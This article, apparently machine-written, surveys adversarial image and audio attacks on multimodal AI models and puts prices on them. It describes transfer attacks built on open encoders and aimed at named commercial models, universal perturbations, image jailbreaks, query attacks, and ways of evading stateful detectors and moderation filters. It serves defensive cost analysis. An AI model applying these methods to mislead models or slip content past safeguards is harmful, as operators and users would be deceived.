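# What It Costs to Attack and to Defend AI Models Through Images and Sound

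## How attacks through images and sound work, and how their cost is counted

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI model respond wrongly by giving it an input altered for that purpose. Researchers first studied such attacks around 2004, on spam filters. The best-known examples since then are photographs with pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make an image classifier report the wrong object. The weakness matters more now that assistants built on large language models accept photographs, screenshots and voice recordings as well as text, and some act on the contents.

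Images and sound are continuous inputs, which means an attacker can slightly raise or lower any of the many numbers that make them up. In text, an attacker can only swap one token (a word or piece of a word) for another.

Most research on these attacks reports how often they succeed, but says much less about what they cost the attacker or what it costs a model's operator to stop them. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) criticized papers in the field for usually ignoring both sides' expenses and assuming that either every input is hostile or none is. In practice, only a small and unknown share of the inputs an operator receives are hostile, and attackers have limited budgets.

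### From pixels and samples to model inputs

An image encoder turns a picture into something a language model can process. One widely used type of open encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the image consists of 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides the image into 576 square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. A small connecting network then translates these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The model processes the resulting 576 image tokens in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question.

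Models process sound in a similar way. Speech models commonly work with 16,000 samples a second, so a minute of recording becomes 960,000 numbers. Most convert short overlapping windows of sound into a chart of which frequencies are present, and an encoder turns the chart into vectors.

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out that developers often train these encoders separately, on large collections of images or sound alone, and that the finished system inherits their weaknesses. An image that misleads the encoder can also mislead the rest of the system. An attacker who can work on the encoder alone needs far less computation, because an encoder may have a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the language model behind it has many billions.

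The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is a set of small changes, one for each number in the input, computed to make the model respond wrongly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel or sample. Image researchers often use 8/255, which allows a colour value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. Some studies instead cap the number of altered pixels or the total size of the change, so their budgets are not comparable with this one. ε is more a research convention than a limit on criminals. An attacker has little reason to keep the change invisible if software fetches the image from a web page and no person looks at it.

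Finding a good perturbation is an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a measure of failure, called a loss, which is low when the model's output is close to the one the attacker wants. A forward pass runs the input through the model and yields the loss. A backward pass then calculates whether raising each of the 338,688 numbers slightly would increase or reduce the loss. The attacker changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. This procedure is known as projected gradient descent, and the compute it takes is the number of repetitions times the compute for one forward and one backward pass.

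### What access buys

A backward pass requires the model's weights, the values of its parameters. An attacker who has them can make a white-box attack. Anyone can make one against an open-weight model, but against a closed model it requires an insider or stolen weights. The attacker does all the computing on their own machines, so the operator cannot notice the preparation.

An attack made without access to the model's weights is called black-box, and there are two main kinds. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on surrogates, which are open models that resemble the closed target, and then sends the result to the target. This takes about as much computing as a white-box attack but usually succeeds less often. In a query attack, the attacker sends many slightly different inputs to the target and infers from its answers which changes help. This needs no surrogate, but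 the attacker pays the provider's fee for every query, and the operator can detect the queries and block them. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target, such as which encoder it uses.

Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 attack and vulnerability studies, of which 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mixed several levels. Of the same 65 studies, 58 cover images or video and only 9 involve audio, so any estimate of what audio attacks cost relies on fewer studies.

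### Four aims

The cost of a successful attack depends on what the attacker counts as success. The oldest aim is to make a model misperceive its input, so that a classifier names the wrong object or a transcription system writes down a sentence nobody spoke. Checking the result costs almost nothing, because a program can compare the model's output with the one the attacker wanted.

An attacker may instead hide instructions in an image or recording, so that the model treats them as if the user had typed them. The victim is usually the user, whose assistant has opened the image on a web page or in an email. The attacker may get only one try and does not know what question will accompany the image, so the perturbation has to work with many different prompts. This takes more preparation and lowers the success rate. In a crude version that needs no optimisation, the attacker writes legible words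 into the picture.

In jailbreaking, which aims to remove a model's safeguards, the attacker is normally the user. This makes the attack easier because the attacker can choose the accompanying text and try again. The attacker can also compute a universal perturbation, which works when added to many different inputs, and reuse it for a long list of forbidden requests. Success is harder to judge, however, because a person or another model has to decide whether the answer is harmful and usable. A lenient judge counts some failures as successes, which makes the attack seem to take less effort than it does.

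Unlike the other attacks, a slowdown attack may leave the model's answer correct. The attacker wants the operator to use more computing on the input than its sender paid for.

Jain and colleagues sort attacks in a similar way, with 20 of their studies on correctness, 21 on safeguards and 14 on control of the model's behaviour. Their fourth family is poisoning training data, which happens before deployment and has a different cost structure. They have no separate family for slowdown.

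### From operations to dollars

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, a study of attacks on text models, price attacks by counting arithmetic operations, and their method carries over to images and sound. A forward pass takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A backward pass takes about twice as many. Half of that work computes how the loss depends on the weights, which matters in training but not to an attacker who changes only the input, so the convention somewhat overstates the cost of an attack.

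Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters receives an input of 700 tokens, most of them from an image. A forward pass takes 2 × 8 billion × 700, or about 1.1 × 10^13, operations. A forward and a backward pass together take about 3.4 × 10^13, and repeating both a thousand times takes about 3.4 × 10^16.

To convert this into money, we need a chip's speed and rental price. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that is no longer the newest but is still common, has a rated peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for such work. Well-written software might sustain 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At this speed, the thousand repetitions take 84 seconds.

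The rental price varies more than one would expect for a standard product. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Older figures can be even further from current prices. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* starts at $6.62 for late 2023 and reaches $2.80 by March 2026. GPU rents and the price of AI tokens also can't stand in for each other, since Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that they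 moved in opposite directions during 2026.

At $2.95 an hour, the thousand repetitions cost about 7 cents.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of an H100 GPU | $2.95 | EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 |
| 10^18 operations on an H100 | $2.05 | Calculated, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
| One image sent to a commercial API, with a short answer | $0.01 | Assumption |
| One minute of audio sent to a commercial API | $0.02 | Assumption |
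| One day of expert labour | $1,000 | Assumption |

The last three rows are round numbers chosen for worked examples, not quoted prices. Providers' charges vary with the model, image size and answer length, and specialists' day rates vary at least as widely.

The conversion is consistent with one published estimate. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), from Ornn, a company that sells price indexes, estimates that running open models on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are never idle. The conversion gives the same range for models that use about 30 to 85 billion parameters per token, a plausible size for large open models.

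The other check came out worse. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to 10 hours on an L40S, a smaller NVIDIA chip, for one run of their most compute-intensive attack. Their formula implies roughly 5 × 10^17 operations per run on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the chip worked at about 4 per cent of its rated peak. Research code is often this inefficient. A dollar figure derived from an operation count is closer to a floor than to a typical bill, and an actual bill ten times as high would not be surprising. When a study reports the GPU-hours it used, they are a better guide to the cost.

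### The attacker's account

An attacker's spending has a fixed part and a part that grows with use. Samsinger and colleagues put into the first the time spent studying the target, the acquisition or training of a surrogate, hardware, and skilled people. The second consists mainly of the computing for each perturbation and any fee the provider charges per query. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of attempts that share it, m the cost of each attempt and p the success rate, total spending is F + nm and the expected number of successes is np. Dividing one by the other gives

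cost per success = (F/n + m) / p.

Suppose an attacker spends three days of expert labour and 100 GPU-hours preparing a transfer attack, so that the fixed cost F is $3,295. Each attempt costs 7 cents for computing and 1 cent for the API, and one attempt in five succeeds. Over 1,000 attempts, the cost per success is ($3.30 + $0.08) / 0.2, or about $17. An attacker who stops after one success pays about $3,295 for it.

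Labour accounts for most of this cost. Doubling GPU prices would raise the cost per success over 1,000 attempts from $17 to about $19, while doubling the labour would raise it to $32. An error in the assumed day rate therefore affects the estimate far more than the spread in H100 prices does.

The formula also gives the point at which an attack becomes profitable. If failures cost nothing extra, the attacker profits when a success is worth more than the cost per success. If each failure carries a penalty, such as having to replace a banned account, the threshold rises by the penalty times (1 − p)/p. At a success rate of one in five, that adds four penalties per success. Once the attacker has spent F, only m, p and the penalty affect whether to continue. A defence that makes preparation expensive can therefore keep newcomers out, but it does nothing against someone who already has a working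 method.

### The defender's account

The operator's cost of defence over one period, say a month, is

T + cQ + fQL.

T is the cost of training and testing, with any one-off expense spread over the months the defence is in use. Q is the number of requests, and c is the added cost of processing each one. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the defence blocks; f is the rate of false refusals, and L is the loss from each one. Because the operator cannot tell in advance which requests are hostile, c and f apply to all Q requests, whereas the attacker pays only for their own attempts.

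In a hypothetical service that receives 10 million images a month, the operator pays for 20 days of expert testing, so T is $20,000. The operator also runs a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs, with 8 billion parameters. One forward pass over 700 tokens costs about $0.00002 by the conversion above. With a tenfold allowance for idle hardware and inefficient code, c is $0.0002 and cQ is $2,000. If the guard wrongly blocks one request in a thousand and each wrong refusal costs the business $1, that adds $10,000. The total is $32,000, or about a third of a cent per image. If the guard wrongly blocked one request in a hundred, the total would be $122,000, with the same computing bill. L is the hardest of these quantities to measure, and in an example like this one it can exceed the operator's total hardware spending.

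The account leaves out the harm done by successful attacks, which an operator has to weigh against the drawbacks of defence. Samsinger and colleagues made this comparison on a standard benchmark of small images, where adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed inputs, had lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The undefended classifier gave more correct answers overall as long as fewer than about 17 per cent of inputs were hostile. That threshold applies only if all errors are equally bad. It would be much lower for a service where one breach does more damage than a thousand refusals, but the choice would still depend on the share of hostile inputs.

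Combining the two examples shows why. Suppose the defence halves the success rate of the transfer attack, from one in five to one in ten. The attacker's cost per success doubles to about $34. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, the operator spends $32,000 to prevent 100 successes, or $320 each. If they make 100,000 attempts, which is only 1 per cent of the traffic, the same defence prevents 10,000 successes at $3.20 each.

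## The cost of computing an adversarial image

The last example assumed that a transfer attack cost 7 cents of computing per attempt and succeeded one time in five. We can now replace both figures with ones based on experiments on commercial models, at least for an attacker who only wants a model to misdescribe a picture. The success rate is about three times the assumed rate, and the computing costs somewhere between 1.5 and 39 cents per image.

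### One gradient for every pixel

The textbook method, projected gradient descent, starts from an ordinary picture x and repeats a single update:

x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇L(x)))

L is the loss and α is the size of one step. The gradient, ∇L(x), has one entry for every number in the picture, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each step therefore moves every number by the same amount, α, in the direction that lowers the loss, and clipping keeps the total change within ε.

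Discarding the size of the gradient suits this attack because ε limits each number separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving one number less in order to move another further. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, the gradient has 150,528 entries. To a first approximation, one step lowers the loss by α times the sum of their absolute values. That sum can be large even when every entry is tiny, because there are so many of them.

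The attack takes little computation because a single backward pass through the model gives every entry of the gradient. The pass starts at the loss, a single number, and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to convert the loss's sensitivity to each layer's outputs into its sensitivity to that layer's inputs. All the pixels share the calculations for the later layers, so the whole gradient takes only about as much computation as two extra forward passes, which brings each step to the equivalent of three. Someone who could only run the model forwards would have to raise one number in the image, run the model again and note the change in the loss, and do this 150,528 times for a single step.

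### Why open encoders are enough

An attacker cannot run a backward pass through a closed model but can use open image encoders as a substitute. Many of these encoders belong to the CLIP family, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. A CLIP encoder learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vectors for pictures of bicycles end up close to one another and to the vector for the word "bicycle".

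Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants a model to report a bicycle. The attacker chooses any picture of a bicycle as the target and alters the dog photograph to reduce the loss, which is the distance between the encoder's vectors for the two pictures. As the loss falls, the encoder's output for the altered photograph becomes more like its output for the bicycle, and a language model that receives such vectors will describe a bicycle. The attacker does not need to run a language model.

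A perturbation computed on one encoder mostly exploits that encoder's peculiarities, so attackers compute it on several at once. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept images as well as text. When they computed perturbations on three CLIP encoders, their attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With one encoder, the average fell to 14 per cent. This is probably because the closed models' encoders were trained on similar pictures and captions, and so share whatever the open encoders have in common. Developers do not publish enough about their encoders to confirm this.

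Longer reasoning by the target model gave almost no protection. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with the three models' reasoning modes switched on, and the attack's success rates changed by less than three percentage points, rising for two models and falling for the third. They conclude that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins. If so, an operator who pays for more reasoning gets a model that reasons longer from the same corrupted information.

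### Success rates on commercial models

The transfer results closest to current commercial models date from August 2026. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) computed their images on five surrogates, using a machine with one H100. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (an encoder trained on pictures without captions) and InternVL3-1B (a small open multimodal model). The attack ran for 300 steps with ε at 16/255. Each step used five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation would survive whatever processing the closed models apply.

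In tests with 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures on each of five commercial models, the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7 per cent of pairs. The success rate was 55.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, 59.6 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra, 61.4 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Better methods account for much of this. On six slightly older commercial models, Jia and colleagues compared their attack with seven earlier ones, six of which used the same surrogates, ε and number of steps. Of those six attacks, two succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time and the best reached 58.9 per cent, while the new attack reached 75 per cent. Its five copies per step require more computation, but in a smaller test its success rate fell by 18 percentage points without them. In the same test, going from 100 to 300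 steps raised the success rate from 69.5 to 85.5 per cent, but going on to 500 lowered it slightly. An attacker with a large budget therefore soon gains little by buying more computing power, and one with a small budget can benefit from research that others have paid for, including the code that Jia and colleagues have released.

The attacker doesn't need a data-centre chip either. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the best of the seven earlier attacks in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They ran all their experiments on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that NVIDIA launched in 2020. Their method uses the same kinds of surrogate and the same number of steps. When Jia and colleagues tried it on the five models from August, it succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time.

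### From surrogates to dollars

Jia and colleagues don't report a running time, but we can estimate it from the sizes of the surrogate models. As before, a forward pass takes 2 × parameters × tokens operations.

| Surrogate | Parameters (approximate) | Image tokens | Operations per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 49 | 0.01 × 10^12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 196 | 0.03 × 10^12 |
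| DINOv2, base size | 86 million | 256 | 0.04 × 10^12 |
| CLIP ViT-g/14 | 1 billion | 256 | 0.51 × 10^12 |
| InternVL3-1B, image encoder only | 300 million | 1,024 | 0.61 × 10^12 |
| All five | 1.6 billion | | 1.21 × 10^12 |

The exact surrogate versions in the table are assumed to be those used by Li and colleagues, whose method Jia and colleagues followed in choosing theirs. The table leaves out InternVL3's language model, which an attack on image features does not need. The total also rests on the assumption that InternVL3 receives pictures at its usual resolution of 448 by 448 pixels. At 224 by 224, the total would fall by more than a third.

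Each of the 300 steps processes five copies. For each copy, every surrogate runs a forward and a backward pass on the altered picture and a forward pass on the target picture. A backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, so each copy takes the equivalent of four. The total is 300 × 5 × 4 × 1.21 × 10^12, or about 7.3 × 10^15 operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second finishes in 18 seconds, which costs 1.5 cents at $2.95 an hour.

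Real code is slower than the formula predicts, in one published case by a factor of about 26. Yuan and colleagues needed three hours to attack 1,000 image pairs on four H200s, which have the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. That is 43 GPU-seconds per image, while the formula predicts 1.7 seconds for their three surrogates. Part of the gap must come from work that the formula omits, such as matching patches between the two images in a pair. The rest is probably idle hardware, because small encoders use only part of a large chip's capacity unless it processes many images at once.

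If the attack by Jia and colleagues is equally inefficient, each image takes about eight minutes to compute and costs 39 cents. Sending it to the target once adds an assumed API fee of 1 cent. At the mean success rate of 66.7 per cent, each success costs between 4 and 60 cents. The range is 4 to 71 cents for GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the five models, and 3 to 49 cents for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Someone attacking several models would pay less per success, because the same image can be sent to all of them.

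Even the upper figure is small compared with the cost of labour. If a specialist spends one day getting the released code to work, at the assumed rate of $1,000 a day, and then attacks 1,000 pictures, that day's labour adds $1.50 to the cost of each successful attack.

### What counts as a success

All these figures depend on a test that many attackers would find too lenient. Jia and colleagues asked the target model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a rating of 0.5 or more as a success. The instructions to GPT-4o assign ratings of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details". If the target picture shows a woman repairing a red bicycle, "a parked bicycle" might well pass.

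Yuan and colleagues used a similar test and published results for four thresholds. The table below gives the mean success rate over six commercial models, none of them in a reasoning mode. The cost per success is based on their own running time, which comes to 3.5 cents per image at the H100's price, plus 1 cent for the API.

| Similarity needed for success | Mean success rate | Cost per success |
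|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 85% | 5 cents |
| Above 0.5 | 60% | 8 cents |
| Above 0.7 | 42% | 11 cents |
| Above 0.9 | 7% | 67 cents |

At the strictest threshold, 0.9, the success rate ranged from 3.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 to 12.1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so each success cost about nine times as much as it did with the same images at a threshold of 0.5.

The 0.9 threshold probably understates what the attack achieved, because a model could completely mistake the altered picture for the target and still describe it in words that GPT-4o rates at 0.8. Counting keywords avoids this problem but has others. Yuan and colleagues extracted up to three nouns from each target description and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. At least one noun appeared in 73 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but all of them appeared in only 20 to 28 per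 cent. This suggests that the attack usually conveys the main subject but often loses other details.

Li and colleagues reported an average success rate of 63.4 per cent on four commercial models when the reference was the model's own description of the target picture. The average was 19.1 per cent on a different set of photographs, with captions written by people as the reference. They point out that different captions of a photograph describe different aspects of it, so a single description may not match them. Even the unaltered target picture would get less than a perfect score on this test, so part of the drop is due to the test rather than the attack.

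The appropriate test depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a prohibited item past an automated check on an online marketplace may only need the model to get the image's general subject wrong. They may not care which wrong subject it reports, which makes the attack easier. When Li and colleagues counted any description that no longer matched the original picture as a success, their success rate on the same commercial models rose from 63.4 to 90.6 per cent. Someone who wants a model to misread the amount on an invoice needs a precise error, and a similarity rating for captions is a poor guide to how often that would work. Yuan and colleagues say they did not design their method for screenshots full of text.

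The computing needed per success also depends on how much the attacker may change the image. In a smaller test on three commercial models, Yuan and colleagues obtained an average success rate of 4 per cent with the limit on that change, ε, at 4/255, 28 per cent at 8/255, 60 per cent at 16/255 and 80 per cent at 32/255. Each attempt takes the same amount of computing at every limit, so an attacker who keeps to 8/255, the usual limit in image research, needs about twice as much computing per success as one who accepts 16/255.

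### Why safeguards are harder to remove

The evidence that an attacker can remove a model's safeguards with an image computed on other models is much weaker than the evidence that such an image can make the model misidentify an object. A model that mistakes a dog for a bicycle still has its safeguards.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, ICLR 2025) reports the main negative result on transfer between models. Using more than 40 open models, the researchers computed universal image jailbreaks, each a single image meant to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The images worked on the model or group of models used to compute them but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the originals. The researchers found partial transfer only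 between models that started out identical but had slightly different training data, and between successive saved versions of one model. They could improve transfer to a particular target by computing the image on a larger group of models very similar to it. Later papers have reported partial transfer in some other settings.

These results are compatible with a 66.7 per cent success rate on commercial models because the two attacks have different requirements. To make a model misdescribe a picture, the attacker has to move the encoder's output to a region that already represents, for example, "bicycle". Every competent encoder has such a region because all of them were trained on pictures of bicycles, and the language model then processes the wrong input as usual.

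A jailbreak has to change what the language model does with its input. No ordinary photograph means "ignore your safety training", so the attacker has no target picture to imitate. The optimisation looks for unusual vectors that happen to make one language model comply. Whether they work depends on how the developer connected the encoder to that language model and trained the two together, which differs from model to model. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that even a shared encoder did not help.

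Each step of a jailbreak also takes more computation than a step of an attack on the encoders. The loss for a jailbreak depends on the text the language model produces, so every step has to run through that model. In the earlier example, one forward and one backward pass through the model with 8 billion parameters took 3.4 × 10^13 operations. The same passes through all five encoders above take about a ninth as many.

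The success rate matters much more than this ninefold difference. A thousand steps on the larger model cost about 7 cents. If the resulting image transferred to a closed model one time in a thousand, the cost per success would be $70 before any API fees. Dividing by the success rate understates the attacker's cost here, because it assumes that attempts are independent. If an image fails because the target differs from the surrogates, sending it again will not help.

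The operator of a closed model gets some protection, without paying for it, when image jailbreaks fail to transfer from other models. The operator could lose this protection by releasing a close relative of the model with open weights, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks can transfer between close relatives. An open-weight model lacks this protection because the attacker can compute the jailbreak on the model itself. An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture can also indirectly defeat a safeguard that depends on recognising what the picture shows.

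### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks described so far need a new computation for every picture, but a universal perturbation avoids most of that work because it can be reused. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 target pictures and computed one perturbation for each, using 20 source pictures. They then added each perturbation to 30 pictures not used in the computation. GPT-4o described these unseen pictures as something like the target 61.7 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.0 did so 56.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 15.9 per cent.

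An ordinary perturbation rarely works when added to a different picture. Against GPT-4o, one of the strongest image-specific attacks that Lu and colleagues tested succeeded on 93 per cent of the pictures it was computed for and 3.3 per cent of new ones. More varied source pictures make a universal perturbation work better on new ones. Its success rate on new pictures rose from 9 per cent with two source pictures to 42.3 per cent with ten.

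The universal perturbation needs far more computing at the start. Lu and colleagues ran 300 rounds, with one update per round for each of the 80 combinations of 20 source pictures and four views of the target. That is 24,000 updates, 80 times as many as the 300 steps of a typical image-specific attack. If each update costs the same as a step in the attack by Yuan and colleagues, the perturbation costs 80 × 3.5 cents, or about $2.83.

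The cost per success of a universal perturbation falls as the attacker reuses it. With a fixed cost of $2.83, an API fee of 1 cent per picture and the success rate on GPT-4o, a perturbation used once costs $4.60 per success. Over 100 pictures the figure falls to 6 cents, and over 10,000 to less than 2 cents, nearly all of it API fees. An image-specific attack that costs 3.5 cents a picture to compute and succeeds 93 per cent of the time costs 5 cents per success, including the API fee, so the universal perturbation becomes cheaper after about 140 pictures. Both attacks succeed less often on Claude, where Lu and colleagues measured only 18 per cent for the image-specific attack, which makes it expensive too. If it worked as well on Claude as on GPT-4o, the universal perturbation would never become cheaper there.

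Reusing a perturbation also lets the attacker alter pictures as they arrive, without seeing them in advance, because adding it to a picture takes a fraction of a second on any computer.

The success rates should be discounted more than those for image-specific attacks. Lu and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.3 as a success, and the other three groups told their judge that ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar". GPT-4o's descriptions of unseen pictures contained at least two of the target's three keywords in 34.5 per cent of cases and all three in 9.9 per cent. Requiring all three keywords would raise the cost per success over 10,000 pictures from less than 2 cents to about 10 cents.

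An attacker can spread part of the fixed cost over many targets. Lu and colleagues computed a common starting point from many targets and then adapted it to each one. After 50 rounds of adaptation, the perturbation succeeded on 54.7 per cent of unseen pictures with GPT-4o, compared with 52 per cent after 300 rounds without the shared starting point. Once an attacker has computed a starting point or found a published one, a new target takes about a sixth of the computing, which costs 47 cents.

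## The cost of finding an attack by querying the deployed model

If a prepared image fails on a closed model, the attacker can switch to a query attack. This avoids most of the computing, but the attacker must pay query fees and risks being noticed.

### Learning from answers

Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate from the model's answers which way to change each pixel. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, such as "dog, 83 per cent", and small changes in the score show which alterations help. If the service returns only a label, each query shows only which side of a boundary the picture is on, so the attacker usually needs more queries.

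The first attack to rely on labels alone took more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that later methods cut that number by a factor of ten to a thousand. With ε at 8/255 on a standard image classifier, they measured a median of 3,591 queries for one widely used method and 328 for a newer one. Image-classification services charged up to $1.50 per thousand queries at the time, so those queries would have cost up to $5.39 and $0.49. At the 1 cent per image assumed earlier for a multimodal model, they would cost $36 and $3.28.

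The second pair of figures is less certain. Most of these experiments test attacks on classifiers, which output one label from a fixed list. An assistant answers in sentences, so the attacker needs a way to measure progress from those sentences.

### One defence, priced twice

All these methods send many near-copies of one picture, which honest users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on that difference. A small neural network converts each query into 256 numbers, which are similar for similar pictures, and the operator stores them for each account. If a query's average distance from its 50 nearest stored neighbours falls below a threshold, the detector flags it and the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures.

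The researchers also tried to evade their own detector. Their best adaptive attack disguised each query so that near-copies looked less alike. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time but triggered 97 detections on average. They then estimated the cost for an attacker who has a single account, knows which queries the detector would flag and wants to avoid every detection. If the operator stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated pictures before each risky query to push the old ones out. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries, which cost about $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand. Without the defence, an adversarial image cost about $20. The storage would cost the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

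The cost depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker uses a single account. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban needs 97 accounts but no filler, which is cheaper if each account costs less than about $15.

Two later defences, Blacklight and PIHA, compare each query with those of all users, so new accounts do not help, and they reject similar queries instead of banning the sender. In tests reported in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023), Blacklight stopped every standard attack. But an adaptive attacker can learn from rejections how different two queries must be to get through, and space them accordingly. For every combination of defence and dataset in the main tests, at least one attack adjusted in this way succeeded 99 per cent of the time or more.

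The Blacklight defence added little to the cost of an attack. One attack on a classifier of small pictures took about 900 queries without a defence and 1,500 with Blacklight, a difference of less than $1. Blacklight added about $18 in the hardest case, where the attacker saw only labels and had to produce one particular wrong label on larger pictures.

The $18 figure excludes failed attempts, because Feng and colleagues averaged the queries over successful attempts only. Against Blacklight, the attack in the hardest case succeeded only half the time, with a limit of 100,000 queries per attempt. If every failed attempt used all 100,000 queries, each success would cost about $190. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could use a much cheaper attack, which took about 1,000 queries and succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

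The price of a query hardly changed between 2019 and 2023. The biggest change was in the consequence of a detection. In the 2019 estimate, avoiding a detection took 10,000 filler queries, which cost $15. In the 2023 estimate, a detected attacker lost only one query, worth a fraction of a cent, and learned something from it.

Attacks had also come to need fewer queries. A standard label-only attack in 2019 took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, whereas the attacks of 2023 took between 67 and 1,063. The comparison is rough, since some of the later attacks had an easier goal or used the model's scores. Feng and colleagues got past the original 2019 defence with only 2 to 21 accounts. That defence cannot flag an account that has sent fewer than about 50 queries, so an attacker needs roughly one account for every 50 queries.

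An operator can make the detector stricter, but it then flags more images from honest users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false alarms rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of about a million ordinary images, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. For the hypothetical service with 10 million images a month and a loss of $1 per false refusal, the extra false alarms would raise the monthly loss from $20,000 to $90,000.

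Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of monitoring in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that researchers dismiss it because a perfectly informed attacker can get around it, although real attackers have to find out which defense they face. In their tests, a version of Blacklight that remembered only 50 queries caught 76 to 87 of 100 query attacks. Padding the attack with enough unrelated queries defeated it, but the attacker had to guess how many queries it remembered, and would be detected if the guess was too low or waste money if it was too high.

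They also found no false alarms among 117,577 landmark photographs, 10,000 small pictures and 4,890 voice commands. However, test collections contain few of the repeats that real customers send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may mistake for an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false alarms and the success of adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time. Researchers are still proposing replacements. The 2023 estimate in dollars seems to be the most recent.

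Even a perfect detector of this kind would leave transfer attacks untouched, because they send the target a single finished image.

### Queries that cost an account

A different kind of detection needs no record of past queries. Suppose someone wants to get a prohibited picture past a social network's filter. Whenever the filter recognises a test picture as prohibited, the attacker has committed a violation under their own account name. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price an attack as

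cost = (all queries × basic price) + (flagged queries × penalty).

The penalty for a flagged query may be a suspended account or the attention of a human reviewer, who could end the attack even if the attacker has other accounts. Researchers had designed their attacks to reduce the total number of queries and ignored how many were flagged. In the six attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, the classifier flagged between 50 and 84 per cent of the queries.

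Several attacks have been redesigned to approach the filter's boundary mostly from the permitted side, so that fewer queries are flagged. One was tried on a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. The original attack needed a median of 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned version 12. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the 86 additional queries cost 13 cents and save 13 accounts, so the redesigned attack is cheaper if an account costs more than a cent. The detector imposed no penalties, so these account numbers are calculated, and nobody has tested them against a live platform.

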